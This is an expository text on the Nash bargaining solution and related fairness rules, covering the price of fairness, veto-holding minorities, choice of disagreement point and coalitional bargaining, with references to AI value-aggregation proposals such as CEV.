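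With more groups, voting power can take values between these extremes without following population closely. Suppose three language groups have one, four and five million people, and an agreement needs votes from representatives of more than five million. The largest group completes the winning coalition in four of the six orders in which the groups can join, and each of the others does so in one. The weights are therefore 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, so the group of one million has as much bargaining power as the group of four million.

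Laruelle and Valenciano (2008), in *Bargaining in Committees of Representatives*, start from the sizes of the groups that the members represent and look for a "neutral" voting rule. They base it on the Nash solution, as a compromise between equality and efficiency. Together with Kalai's result, this points to a voting rule under which each representative's power is proportional to the number of people represented. No such rule exists for the two language groups with one representative each. Either both representatives have a veto or one of them can decide alone, so the power indices can only be 1/2 and 1/2, or 0 and 1.

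Appointing ten delegates, one for each million residents, secures the smaller group a tenth of the airtime only if the larger group really does seek a consensus or the voting rule gives the smaller group's delegate a veto. Any voting rule that treats the delegates alike gives each an index of 1/10, so the smaller group gets 0.1 and the larger group 0.9. But the index treats every order of joining as equally likely, and nine delegates who speak the same language have good reason to join together. If a simple majority suffices, they can take all the airtime, just as a single representative with nine votes could.

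## The Nash product as a sum of logarithms, and its cost in total utility

When ten million residents bargain over a television channel, the Nash solution maximises a product of ten million gains. Such products are unwieldy. If half of a population of that size gained 1 and the other half gained 4, the product would have about three million digits. Maximising the sum of the logarithms gives the same outcome, and so does maximising their average over the n parties:

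[log(x₁ − d₁) + log(x₂ − d₂) + … + log(xₙ − dₙ)] / n.

In the example, the average log gain is log 2, and it would be the same with only ten parties. Exponentiating it gives 2, the geometric mean of the gains.

The average depends only on the share of the population that has each gain. For the two language groups, it equals 0.1 × log x₁ + 0.9 × log x₂, which is the logarithmic form of Kalai's weighted Nash solution.

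### The weight on each party

A small increase in a party's gain g raises log g by roughly the increase divided by g. Each party's utility therefore has a weight of 1/g, so a party that gains 1 has ten times the weight of a party that gains 10.

These weights lead to a test for the Nash outcome. Let gᵢ be party i's gain at the Nash outcome and uᵢ its gain at any other feasible outcome. Then

(u₁ − g₁)/g₁ + (u₂ − g₂)/g₂ + … + (uₙ − gₙ)/gₙ ≤ 0.

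If the sum were positive, the parties could raise the sum of logarithms by moving a small part of the way towards the other outcome, which they can do because the feasible set is convex. The Nash outcome would then not be the maximum. Conversely, an outcome that passes the test against every alternative has the largest sum of logarithms, because log(uᵢ/gᵢ) never exceeds (uᵢ − gᵢ)/gᵢ.

Each term in the test is a proportional change. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, trace the idea to Nash's standard for two people, under which a transfer is justified if the recipient's utility rises by a larger percentage than the giver's falls. With more parties, we add up the percentage changes. Operations researchers and network engineers call the resulting rule proportional fairness.

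In the television example, moving from the Nash division to equal airtime would raise the gains of one million residents by 400 per cent and lower the gains of the other nine million by about 44 per cent. When each percentage change is weighted by the number of residents it affects, the two cancel exactly.

Nash's proof rescales utilities so that each of the n parties gains 1 at the Nash outcome. In these units, no feasible total gain exceeds n, so the Nash outcome is both egalitarian and utilitarian.

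### Between the utilitarian rule and maximin

The logarithm belongs to a family of functions that Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, use to compare rules. Each member maximises the sum of

gᵢ^(1 − α) / (1 − α),

where α is zero or more and expresses aversion to inequality. At α = 1 the formula would divide by zero, and the logarithm takes its place. A party with gain g has weight 1/g^α. The same family can be written as power means: α = 0 ranks outcomes by the arithmetic mean of the gains, α = 1 by the geometric mean and α = 2 by the harmonic mean. As α grows without limit, the outcome approaches that of leximin.

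The table applies the family to the television channel, where the parties' gains are their shares of airtime.

| α | Weight of a gain of 1 relative to a gain of 10 | Smaller group's airtime | Average gain per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (utilitarian) | 1 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| 1 (Nash) | 10 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| No limit (leximin) | No limit | 0.50 | 0.50 |

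At α = 2 the smaller group gets a quarter of the airtime, the same share it gets when the representatives' Nash exponents are proportional to the square root of population. Square-root weights may therefore have a justification in bargaining that is unrelated to voting, because they give the same division as a stronger priority for small gains, at least when two groups divide a fixed total.

The solution is scale invariant only when α = 1. For any other α, changing the unit of one party's utility changes that party's weight relative to everyone else's. So a group that cannot agree on how to compare its members' utilities cannot freely choose α to suit its views on inequality.

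### Priority for the worse off

The weight 1/g is larger for parties that gain less from the agreement. This resembles prioritarianism, the view in ethics that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, but a party's gain g can be very different from how well off it is.

Suppose a wealthy party has a utility of 20 without an agreement and a poor party has 0. An agreement creates ten more units to divide. The Nash solution gives each party five, leaving them with 25 and 5. The wealthy party can even count as the worse off. If an agreement would leave them with 21 and 8, the wealthy party gains only 1 while the poor party gains 8, so a further small benefit to the wealthy party has eight times the weight of the same benefit to the poor party.

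The Nash solution gives a high weight to a party that gains little from agreement. This makes sense as an account of bargaining, since a party with a good fallback loses little by walking away, but not as an account of priority for the badly off. For example, a developer that could profitably deploy an AI system without an agreed specification would get a high weight because it would gain little from agreeing to one.

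Kaneko and Nakamura (1979), in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, avoid this by measuring gains from a state that is among the worst imaginable for everybody, instead of from the disagreement point. If that state gives both parties 0, the product of their utilities is largest when the poor party gets all ten units, provided the wealthy party keeps its 20. Without that condition, the product is largest when the wealthy party also hands over five of its own units, which leaves both with 15. The new baseline fits the prioritarian reading better, but somebody has to decide what the worst state is, and a party with a good fallback may refuse to take part.

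The priority is also unaffected by differences in how much people benefit. If one party gets a thousand times as much utility from every option as another, each unit of the first party's utility has a thousandth of the weight, and the two effects cancel. The rule therefore doesn't favour people who benefit greatly, or compensate people who benefit little from anything, perhaps because of illness.

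Another difficulty is that the Nash solution can rank a lottery above all of its possible results. Suppose a couple can go to the park, which gives one of them a gain of 1 and the other 0, or to the cinema, which does the reverse. The product is 0 for either outing and 1/4 for a coin toss between them, so the Nash solution ranks the toss above both outings. A utilitarian is indifferent between all three. No individual who maximises expected utility could rank the toss highest, because a lottery's expected utility is never higher than that of its best prize.

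Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, defended this kind of averaging in a 2022 series of forum posts on what he calls geometric rationality. In *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational*, he accepts that the averaging violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for consistent choice between lotteries. One can defend the couple's preference because the toss gives both of them a chance. But once the coin has landed, under the same rule they would prefer to toss it again, so a group that uses the rule has to commit to the first result.

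### Mariotti's argument from impartiality

In *Fair Bargains*, Mariotti defends the Nash solution as a fair rule with a much weaker comparison between people. One outcome Suppes–Sen dominates another if we can reassign its gains among the parties so that every party does better than in the other outcome. For example, gains of (1, 5) dominate gains of (4, 0.5), because swapping the first pair gives (5, 1). Utilitarians and supporters of maximin both accept this judgement, which assumes only that it doesn't matter who gets which gain.

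Mariotti proves that the Nash solution is the only scale invariant rule that never selects a dominated outcome. He imagines an arbitrator who believes that people's gains are comparable in principle but cannot discover the right scales. This arbitrator wants a decision that would still be acceptable if the true scales became known.

Suppose two parties divide four units, and a scale invariant rule gives them (1, 3) instead of the Nash outcome (2, 2). The true scale of party 1's utility may be 1.7 times the one in use, which would make the chosen outcome (1.7, 3) and the rejected one (3.4, 2). Swapping the two parties' gains in the rejected outcome gives (2, 3.4), which is better for both than (1.7, 3). The general proof shows that such a rescaling exists for any choice other than the Nash outcome. No swapped outcome dominates the Nash outcome under any scale, because swapping gains leaves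 their product unchanged, and a dominating outcome would have a larger product.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution fails the requirement. In Mariotti's example, the feasible set has corners (0, 0), (0, 1), (0.625, 1) and (1.125, 0), and the solution selects (0.78, 0.69). The set also contains (0.725, 0.8). Swapping the parties' positions turns this into (0.8, 0.725), which gives both parties more than the selected point.

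Mariotti proves the main result for two parties and extends it to any number. In a large population, one outcome dominates another if, at every level of gain, at least as large a share of the population exceeds that level, and at some levels a larger share does. Like the average logarithm, this criterion compares distributions. For two parties, Mariotti also shows that no other feasible outcome is better for both, even after the parties average their gains with the swapped version.

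The argument doesn't require contraction independence, the most disputed of Nash's axioms, or convex feasible sets. It is weaker where people can compare gains directly, since the egalitarian and utilitarian rules also avoid dominated outcomes when the scales are known. The objection about good fallbacks also remains, because Mariotti applies the comparison to gains over disagreement.

### The largest possible loss

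A rule that gives priority to small gains usually produces a smaller total than the utilitarian rule. In the television example, the Nash solution lowers the average gain from 0.90 to 0.82, a loss of 9 per cent. Bertsimas and colleagues call this proportion the price of fairness and ask how large it can be. They assume that the feasible set is convex, that disagreement gives everyone 0 and that every party has the same maximum utility, which we can set to 1. The largest possible loss is then at most

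1 − (2√n − 1)/n

under the Nash solution and

1 − 4n/(n + 1)²

under relative leximin, which they call max-min fairness.

| Parties | Nash: largest loss | Relative leximin: largest loss | Nash: share always kept | Relative leximin: share always kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.81 | 0.961 | 0.19 | 0.039 |
| 10,000 | 0.980 | 0.9996 | 0.020 | 0.0004 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.998 | 0.999996 | 0.002 | 0.000004 |

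The share of the maximum total utility that the Nash solution guarantees shrinks roughly as 2/√n, compared with 4/n for relative leximin. With a million parties, both solutions can lose nearly all of that total, but the Nash solution guarantees 500 times as much as relative leximin.

A later paper, *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2023), contains a shorter proof of the Nash bound. In outline:

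1. Write gᵢ for the Nash utilities, uᵢ for the utilitarian ones and T for the utilitarian total. The test for the Nash outcome says that the ratios uᵢ/gᵢ add up to at most n. It also says this about the outcome in which party i gets its maximum of 1, so 1/gᵢ is at most n and gᵢ is at least 1/n.
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the products uᵢgᵢ times the sum of the ratios uᵢ/gᵢ is at least T². The products therefore add up to at least T²/n.
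3. The rest of the Nash total is the sum of the terms (1 − uᵢ)gᵢ. Since every gᵢ is at least 1/n, this is at least (n − T)/n.
4. Adding the two parts and dividing by T shows that the Nash solution keeps at least (T + n/T − 1)/n of the utilitarian total. This is smallest when T = √n, where it equals (2√n − 1)/n.

Bertsimas and colleagues prove the bound for relative leximin using only the first round of the procedure, in which every party reaches the same utility φ. The parties then have at least nφ in total, and the utilitarian total cannot exceed n + 1 − 1/φ. The ratio of the first quantity to the second is lowest at φ = 2/(n + 1). The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution stops after the first round, so the same bound on this ratio applies to it when there is free disposal.

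### Networks that reach the bounds

Bertsimas and colleagues show that both bounds are attainable, using a communication line with several links, each with capacity 1. Short-distance users each send data over one link, and no two of them share a link. Long-distance users each need every link at once. Each user's utility is its transmission rate.

In a network with ten links, ten short-distance users and 90 long-distance users, the utilitarian rule gives all the capacity to the short-distance users, because each unit for a long-distance user takes up a unit on all ten links. The Nash solution gives each short-distance user 0.1 and each long-distance user 0.01, which reduces total utility from 10 to 1.9. A second network, with 50 short-distance and 49 long-distance users, is the worst case for relative leximin.

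| Network | Rule | Each short-distance user | Each long-distance user | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 short, 90 long | Utilitarian | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| | Nash | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.9 |
| | Relative leximin | 0.011 | 0.011 | 1.1 |
| 50 short, 49 long | Utilitarian | 1 | 0 | 50 |
| | Nash | 0.51 | 0.01 | 25.7 |
| | Relative leximin | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.98 |

In the first network, the allocation that maximizes total utility gives 90 of the 100 users nothing. They would do no worse without an agreement, so they have no reason to accept it. The Nash solution's 81 per cent loss is therefore relative to an outcome that would be hard to reach by bargaining.

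In the second network, the Nash solution loses about half of the maximum total utility, and relative leximin loses 96 per cent. Compared with relative leximin, the Nash solution gives each long-distance user half as much and each short-distance user 25 times as much.

In 2012, Bertsimas and colleagues extended the analysis to the whole family of rules indexed by α. The share of the maximum total utility that a rule is guaranteed to keep shrinks in proportion to n^(−α/(α + 1)), so a stronger aversion to inequality can sacrifice more of the total in large groups. They also measured how far the worst-off party's utility can fall below the maximin level. In the worst case, that party keeps a share of the maximin level proportional to n^(−1/α), or to 1/n under the Nash solution.

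### Why the worst case is not typical

The proportional loss in a given dispute can stay the same as more people take part, even though the bounds approach 1 as n grows. If every party to a shared decision gains the same number of copies, as in Kalai's version of replication, the distribution of gains for each possible decision stays the same, and so does the proportional loss. A channel for ten million residents and one for ten thousand both lose 9 per cent if the two languages have the same shares of the population.

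A larger population allows more extreme mixes of users. With a million users, the communication line reaches the Nash bound only if exactly 1,000 are short-distance users and 999,000 are long-distance users. If half of the million were short-distance users, the Nash solution would lose only about half of the total utility, while relative leximin would still lose almost all of it.

The largest possible losses are small when there are few parties. The original Nash bound is exact only when n is a perfect square, as in all four rows of the table of bounds. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* gives the exact bound for every n, which for two parties is 6.7 per cent rather than 8.6. The largest possible loss for two parties under relative leximin is 11.1 per cent. In the tariff negotiation between the Union and the candidate country, where both maximum utilities are 1, the actual losses are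 0.5 per cent for the Nash solution and 1.1 per cent for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

The assumption of equal maximum utilities is more important. If utilities have no common unit, setting every maximum to 1 is a convention, and the "total" that a rule loses depends on it. If they do have a common unit, such as money or years of healthy life, the maxima may be very unequal. Suppose a million parties take turns using a machine, and one benefits vastly more than all the others together. The Nash solution and relative leximin both give each party a millionth of the time, which loses nearly all of the total utility that the utilitarian solution would achieve.

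*Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* shows that when the parties' maxima are unequal, the loss can come arbitrarily close to 1 − 1/n under either rule. The Nash solution's large advantage in the worst case therefore depends on the maxima being equal or similar. With nine parties, its largest loss rises from 44 per cent when the maxima are equal to almost 89 per cent when one party's maximum is far larger than the others.

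Nicosia, Pacifici and Pferschy (2015) prove in *Price of Fairness for Allocating a Bounded Resource* that the Nash loss cannot exceed 1 − 1/n if some outcome passes the test of proportional changes. The ratios uᵢ/gᵢ then add up to at most n, so no other outcome can give any party more than n times its Nash utility, or give all parties together more than n times the Nash total. The proof does not require a convex feasible set.

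Without convexity, however, there may be no outcome that passes the test. Suppose two parties can choose between the utility pairs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.01, 0.01), and cannot use lotteries. Maximising the product selects the last pair and loses 98 per cent of the total. If they accept a coin toss between the first two, each expects 1/2 and they lose nothing. Without lotteries, fairness can therefore reduce total utility by far more than the bounds for convex problems allow.

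A smaller worst-case loss does not guarantee a smaller loss in every problem. Nicosia and colleagues show that an outcome that passes the test never has a lower total than the maximin outcome when there are two parties, but can when there are three. Suppose three parties can choose (1, 2, 10), (1.2, 1.2, 12) or a lottery between them. The Nash solution selects the first option, with a total of 13, and maximin selects the second, with a total of 14.4. In this case, helping the worst-off party also helps the best-off party, at the expense of the one in the middle.

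Studies of particular systems give some idea of losses outside the worst case. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* reports that Dickerson, Procaccia and Sandholm (2014) found that fairness caused little loss in a standard model of kidney exchange, using both real and simulated data, although their definitions of fairness may differ from the Nash solution. It also reports that Hasankhani and Khademi (2022), who modelled the allocation of hearts for transplant in the United States, found a smaller loss under proportional fairness than under max-min fairness. Both studies concern scarce organs, and an organ given to one patient is unavailable to others, so the losses may be quite different when a population has to agree on one shared rule.

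## One hard-to-satisfy party among many

Under the Nash solution, a party that gains g has a weight of 1/g, which grows without limit as g approaches 0. That seems to let one party that gains almost nothing from any agreement control the outcome for everyone else. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026), which studies how to allocate resources while protecting personal data, raises the related concern that one person with a welfare of 0 reduces both the product and the minimum of everyone's welfare to 0, whatever the rest of the data contain. The paper maximises the sum instead.

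The observation is correct, but it concerns the product at one outcome. The Nash solution selects the outcome with the largest product, so it avoids leaving anyone with 0. The other parties need to know how much they must give up to keep the hard-to-satisfy party above 0.

### One shared decision

Suppose a town wants to replace an old power plant and has to decide how much to run the new one, from s = 0 (never) to s = 1 (always). If the residents don't agree, the old plant stays and everyone gains 0. Of the n residents, n − 1 gain s. The last resident would rather keep the new plant idle and gains e(1 − s), where e is small, say 0.001.

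The Nash solution maximises

s^(n − 1) × e(1 − s),

which peaks at s = (n − 1)/n. Since e multiplies the whole expression, it has no effect on where the peak lies. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives everyone half of their greatest possible gain, so s = 1/2. The egalitarian solution sets s equal to e(1 − s), which gives s = e/(1 + e).

With a million residents, the plant runs at 0.999999 of capacity under the Nash solution, at half under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, and at about 0.001 under the egalitarian solution. The opponent dominates only under the egalitarian solution, which limits everyone else to the small amount she can gain. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, she counts for as much as all the others together.

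Her weight of 1/g has so little effect under the Nash solution because even a slight concession to her reduces it sharply. Doubling her gain adds log 2, about 0.69, to the sum of logarithms, however small the gain was. When n is large, that increase justifies a proportional loss of about 0.69/(n − 1) for each other party. With a million residents, the loss is 0.00007 per cent each. Even multiplying her gain by a trillion would justify a loss of only 0.003 per cent each.

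Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, prove a result that exactly describes the opponent's influence. They apply the weighted Nash solution to a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. The theories are the parties, and each is weighted by the person's confidence in it. If two theories favour different options and disagreement gives each theory its worst outcome, the solution selects each option with probability equal to the weight of the theory that favours it. In the town, this is equivalent to letting a randomly drawn resident decide, so the opponent has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding.

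The Nash solution is scale invariant, so the hard-to-satisfy party's influence would be diluted just as much even if she had a great deal at stake. The utilitarian rule, by contrast, would never run the plant if her gain were 2,000,000 × (1 − s). *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) notes that a sum of utilities needs a separate normalisation.

The worry about tiny gains does apply to rules that give small gains more priority than the Nash solution does. Within the family indexed by α, where the Nash solution has α = 1, the town's outcome satisfies

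(1 − s)/s = [e^(1 − α)/(n − 1)]^(1/α).

At α = 2, a million residents run the plant at 0.97 if e is 0.001, but at only 0.03 if e is a billionth. A related result appears in *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), which uses rules with α above 1 to choose whose preference data to collect for AI systems. If a single allocation is best under maximin, a rule with a strong enough aversion to inequality selects it whatever positive weights the parties have. Giving the opponent a tiny weight would then no longer dilute her influence.

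An opponent can do better under the Nash solution if the town settles several matters together. Suppose it has ten equally important decisions of this kind, and she cares about only one. Settling them together moves that decision 10/n of the way towards her position, rather than 1/n, because she loses nothing by conceding the other nine. With as many decisions as residents, she gets her way completely on the one she cares about.

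Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this kind of dependence against the Nash solution. In their example, two theories disagree about two choices. Tossing a coin over each choice gives each theory an expected value of 0, while bargaining over both choices together gives each theory 9. The rule doesn't determine which choices to group together, and for a small minority with one intense concern, the grouping may matter more than the rule.

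### A party with a limit

In the example so far, the opponent is never worse off than with the old plant, so she never has a reason to refuse. Suppose instead that she has a lung condition and lives beside the new plant, and that her gain is c − s. If s is greater than c, she would prefer to keep the old plant.

The Nash solution now maximises s^(n − 1) × (c − s), which peaks at s = c(n − 1)/n. With c = 0.1 and a million residents, the plant runs at 0.0999999. She gains a ten-millionth, while each of the other residents gives up about 0.9.

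| Rule, with a million residents | s if the opponent gains 0.001(1 − s) | s if the opponent gains 0.1 − s |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.999999 | 0.0999999 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Egalitarian | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Utilitarian | 1 | 1 |
| Utilitarian, with nobody below disagreement | 1 | 0.1 |

The last row shows that even a rule that only maximizes the total stops at 0.1 if it has to respect her right to refuse. The Nash outcome falls short of full operation by 0.9000001. Her veto accounts for 0.9 of that and her weight for 0.0000001. Under the Nash solution, an extreme party therefore dominates almost entirely through its veto rather than its weight.

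Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that a party with little to gain from agreement has a stronger bargaining position. In the town, halving c strengthens the opponent's position in this way. It brings her best outcome closer to what she has without an agreement, and it halves everyone else's gain. Halving e has no such effect because it only changes the unit of her utility.

*The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026) sets out a standard model of legislation by Romer and Rosenthal in which a limit of this kind also arises. An executive with veto power has an ideal policy and a loss equal to the squared distance from it. If the status quo is 0, the executive accepts only policies up to twice the ideal. A resident whose ideal operating level is 0.05 therefore accepts levels up to 0.1. If she takes the opponent's place, the Nash outcome is 0.1 × n/(n + 1), again just below the limit.

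### Many vetoes

The strictest limit tends to fall as the number of parties grows. If each resident's limit is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the average limit is 1/2, but the lowest of n limits averages 1/(n + 1). A thousand residents could agree to run the plant at about a thousandth at most, and a million at about a millionth. If some residents also refused any level below their own minimum, there might be no level that everyone accepts.

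The chance of unanimity on a yes-or-no decision falls just as fast. If each of 1,000 parties independently accepts with probability 0.99, the probability that all of them accept is about 0.00004. For a million parties to have an even chance of unanimity, each can have at most about a one in 1.4 million chance of objecting.

Lotteries can help a great deal here. Suppose there are a thousand possible policies, each party has an independent 1 per cent chance of rejecting each one, and each party gains 1 from any policy it accepts. With a thousand parties, probably no policy suits everyone, but they could agree to draw one at random. The unluckiest party probably rejects about 21 policies, so it still expects to gain from the draw unless it loses more than about 47 from each policy it rejects. With a million parties, the unluckiest probably rejects about 28, and the loss it can tolerate falls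 only to about 35.

A lottery works here because the parties object to different policies. It doesn't help when one party objects to all of them. The resident beside the plant, for example, would refuse any lottery with an average operating level above 0.1. A lottery also requires the parties to accept the result of the draw, even if they lose.

Compensation is another way to avoid a veto. Raising s from 0.1 to 1 lowers that resident's utility by 0.9. If utility could be transferred like money, the others could make up the loss by contributing about a millionth each. But it is hard to find out who loses how much. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, study yes-or-no decisions that require everyone's agreement when each party privately knows what the decision is worth to it. If these values are independent, the probability that the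 group approves a worthwhile change approaches zero as parties are added.

Lehrer and Neeman (2000), in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, obtain a similar result when the group also chooses the degree of change and neighbours' interests may be correlated. In a large group, the outcome stops depending on what the members want. It either stays close to the status quo or makes some members worse off against their will. Each report has almost no effect on whether the change happens, so members have little to lose by overstating their losses.

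The result covers only procedures that ignore who submitted which report. Lehrer and Neeman acknowledge that earlier work reached far more optimistic conclusions by tailoring payments to individuals, but they doubt that anyone could collect enough information to do this in a large group. Their most striking real example is the American oil industry, where owners generally agree that it is efficient to run a whole field as one unit. As late as 1975, more than a century after the first discovery, as many as 60 per cent of the fields in Oklahoma and 80 per cent in Texas were not fully unified. These figures fit the theory, but they don't show how much of the failure was due to the number of owners and how much to uncertainty about what each owner's share was worth.

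### Moving the disagreement point

Another resident might also gain 0.1 − s, but only because he hates the look of the plant. The bargaining rules use only utilities, so they treat him exactly like the resident with the lung condition. Any remedy that also uses only utilities has to protect both of them or override both.

One such remedy is to measure gains from a different baseline. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider three: each party's worst available outcome, a lottery in which one randomly chosen party decides alone, and a fixed default such as doing nothing. With the worst-outcome baseline, the neighbour's gain becomes 1 − s. Under the Nash solution, the plant then runs at 0.999999, and she ends up 0.9 worse off than with the old plant. In moral uncertainty, one is free to choose a baseline because theories can't actually block an agreement, but an institution that can block one has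 no reason to accept a baseline chosen as if it couldn't.

The worst-outcome baseline can also disadvantage a party for being vulnerable to bad outcomes. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, a grant-maker is undecided between a theory that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans. Under the two theories, cash transfers score (10, 10), leaflets promoting veganism score (20, 0) and eradicating a disease scores (15, 9). If the theories have equal weight, the Nash solution selects eradication. A fourth applicant then proposes injecting rats with random chemicals, which scores (−50, 0). This isn't the best option under either theory, but it lowers the first theory's baseline from 10 to −50, and the Nash solution switches to cash transfers, which score lowest of the original three under that theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt would therefore look for the worst outcome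 only among Pareto optimal options. That doesn't help the neighbour, since every operating level of the plant is Pareto optimal.

The random-decider baseline has a more serious flaw when some parties want to harm others. Thomas Cederborg described it in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, a post on the forum LessWrong. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a superintelligent AI should do what humanity would want on fuller reflection. In one version, delegates for all people negotiate from the random-decider baseline. Yudkowsky agreed with Cederborg and gave the example of a population in which 1 per cent want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For the other 99 per cent, the baseline is worth at most 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is worse than nothing, so they would hand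 over all resources in exchange for not being harmed.

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) also considers different disagreement points. One is a baseline in which everyone pursues their own values. Another comes from Nash's "threat game", where parties choose what they would do without an agreement in order to improve their bargaining position. The threat game makes the power to hurt others an explicit source of bargaining strength, so it is a poor choice for protecting anyone who is easy to hurt.

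### Limiting losses and weights

Limiting how much a party's loss can count makes such threats less effective. If no loss can count for more than B times the best gain, a harmful group needs more than 1/(1 + B) of the population to make the random-decider baseline worse than nothing. That share is just under 1 per cent if B is 100, and half if B is 1. A commenter on Cederborg's post objected that even with bounded utilities, nobody should gain from wanting to inflict harm. The limit also makes a catastrophic injury count for no more than a much milder one.

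Adding a small constant to every utility has a similar effect. *Who Should We Listen to More?* includes one in its welfare formula, which keeps the formula finite when someone's utility is 0. Adding 0.01 to every gain in the town before applying the Nash solution would raise the neighbour's effective limit from 0.1 to 0.11. The opponent with e = 0.001, who never had a reason to refuse, would lose even her one-in-a-million say if the constant exceeded a billionth.

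*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) notes that Nash welfare is meaningful only when all utilities are positive. It also considers an alternative that subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the average utility. One person in a million hardly affects the standard deviation, so under this rule the plant runs at full capacity despite the neighbour unless the multiple is about 500 or more.

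One can also limit the weight that any one party can take. Maximin results if all the weight can shift to whoever does worst. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) shows that if every group must keep at least a fraction γ of its normal weight, the rule puts weight γ on the average and 1 − γ on the minimum. In the town, the outcome jumps rather than changing gradually as γ passes 1/2. The plant runs at 0.05, the maximin outcome for the neighbour's utilities, when γ is slightly below 1/2, and at full capacity when it is slightly above.

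### Ignoring the extremes

A rule can protect the worst-off share of the population instead of the worst-off person. *Who Should We Listen to More?* defends this kind of protection, and with equal weights its rules maximise a lower bound on the average utility of the bottom share. If the town simply maximised the average gain of its worst-off 1 per cent, or 10,000 people, one neighbour could not stop the plant from running at full capacity. The plant would still run at full capacity if 4,999 people shared her condition, but at 0.05 if 5,001 did. Such a rule protects minorities above a certain size but not smaller ones, however badly the outcome affects them.

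Trimming removes a fixed number of people from the calculation. *Mechanism Design with Outliers and Predictions* (2025) studies how to choose a location that keeps the largest distance small for everyone except a given number of outliers. Its procedure gives nobody a reason to lie about where they are, and the largest distance among the people still counted is at most twice the smallest possible. No other deterministic procedure that removes the incentive to lie can guarantee better. This makes trimming practical, but it leaves out the people who are hardest to accommodate, such as a household far from all the others, or the neighbour in the town if one person is trimmed.

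Some authors would exclude values because of their content. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) argues that AI systems should pursue competence within fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and should accommodate disagreement only inside those limits. Kazeev and Phan worry that negotiating with people who reject the limits would lend legitimacy to their values. If no option satisfies all the limits, the system refuses to act. This approach would override some extreme demands but not the neighbour's, and someone would have to set the limits without the consent of those who reject them. In the discussion of Cederborg's post, one commenter who favoured leaving out fanatics acknowledged that excluding people makes agreement harder and could lead to war.

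*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) keeps all the parties but examines their objections. It defends standards justifiable to every stakeholder on grounds that none can reasonably reject. Where people don't actually agree, it suggests using norms they would hypothetically agree to. This gives the neighbour with the lung condition a much better case than the resident who hates the look of the plant. Whether a veto stands then depends on the reasons for it, which the textbook model has no way to judge.

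Cederborg proposes a narrower test, under which a preference about a particular person counts only if it expresses concern for that person's well-being or the person approves of counting it. That would exclude preferences for others to suffer. It wouldn't help the neighbour, because the other residents want electricity and have no preference about her.

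## Subgroup deals and models of negotiation

The neighbour in the last section could hold the power plant to a tenth of its capacity because nothing could happen without her agreement. In pure bargaining, every party has this veto, and no smaller group can achieve anything on its own. *Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003* (Serrano, 2004) lists examples such as a firm and its union, a cooperative that needs all its workers, and a budget negotiation in which every country has a veto.

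Pure bargaining is accurate only if no group that leaves somebody out can achieve anything by making its own deal. With two parties, this condition always holds because no smaller group could make a deal. With n parties, it has to hold for all 2ⁿ − n − 2 groups that have at least two members and leave somebody out. There are three such groups for three parties, 1,012 for ten and more than 10³⁰ for a hundred.

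### The core

An outcome is in the core if no subgroup acting alone can give all its members more. In pure bargaining, the core contains every Pareto optimal outcome that gives each party at least its disagreement payoff, so it hardly narrows the choice.

If subgroups are powerful, the core can be empty. Suppose three parties divide one unit and any two of them can take all of it. The Nash solution gives each party 1/3, but two parties can leave the third out and take 1/2 each. Under any other division, some pair could also do better by leaving the third party out. To prevent this, each of the three pairs would need at least 1 unit, for a total of at least 3. That total counts each party twice, so the three parties together would need at least 1.5 units, but there is only one.

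The core is also empty if any k of n parties can take the whole unit, for every k below n. Whenever one party has a positive share, the others can take it and divide it among themselves. With a hundred parties and a simple majority, 51 of them can raise their shares from 0.01 to 0.0196. If 99 votes are needed, excluding one party raises the others' shares by only 1 per cent, but the core is still empty. Under unanimity, the core contains every division of the unit.

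If subgroups are less powerful, some outcomes may be in the core. When parties can transfer utility like money and differ only in name, the Nash solution gives each an equal share of the total. This equal division is in the core if no subgroup can get more per member than the whole group. With three parties dividing one unit, for example, any pair could secure up to 2/3 on its own and the equal division could still be in the core.

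### Maximising the product over the core

Compte and Jehiel (2010), in *The Coalitional Nash Bargaining Solution*, account for the power of subgroups by selecting the core outcome with the largest Nash product (the product of the parties' payoffs). Suppose three parties divide one unit, and parties 1 and 2 can secure 0.8 without party 3, while no other pair can secure anything. Equal division gives parties 1 and 2 only 2/3 between them, so it is not in the core. The coalitional Nash solution gives them 0.4 each and party 3 gets 0.2. If the pair could secure only 0.6, this option would not affect the division, and each party would get 1/3.

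A subgroup's option thus works differently from a disagreement point. If parties 1 and 2 had disagreement payoffs of 0.4 each, the Nash solution would give them those amounts and divide the remaining 0.2 equally among all three parties. Parties 1 and 2 would get about 0.47 each, and party 3 about 0.07.

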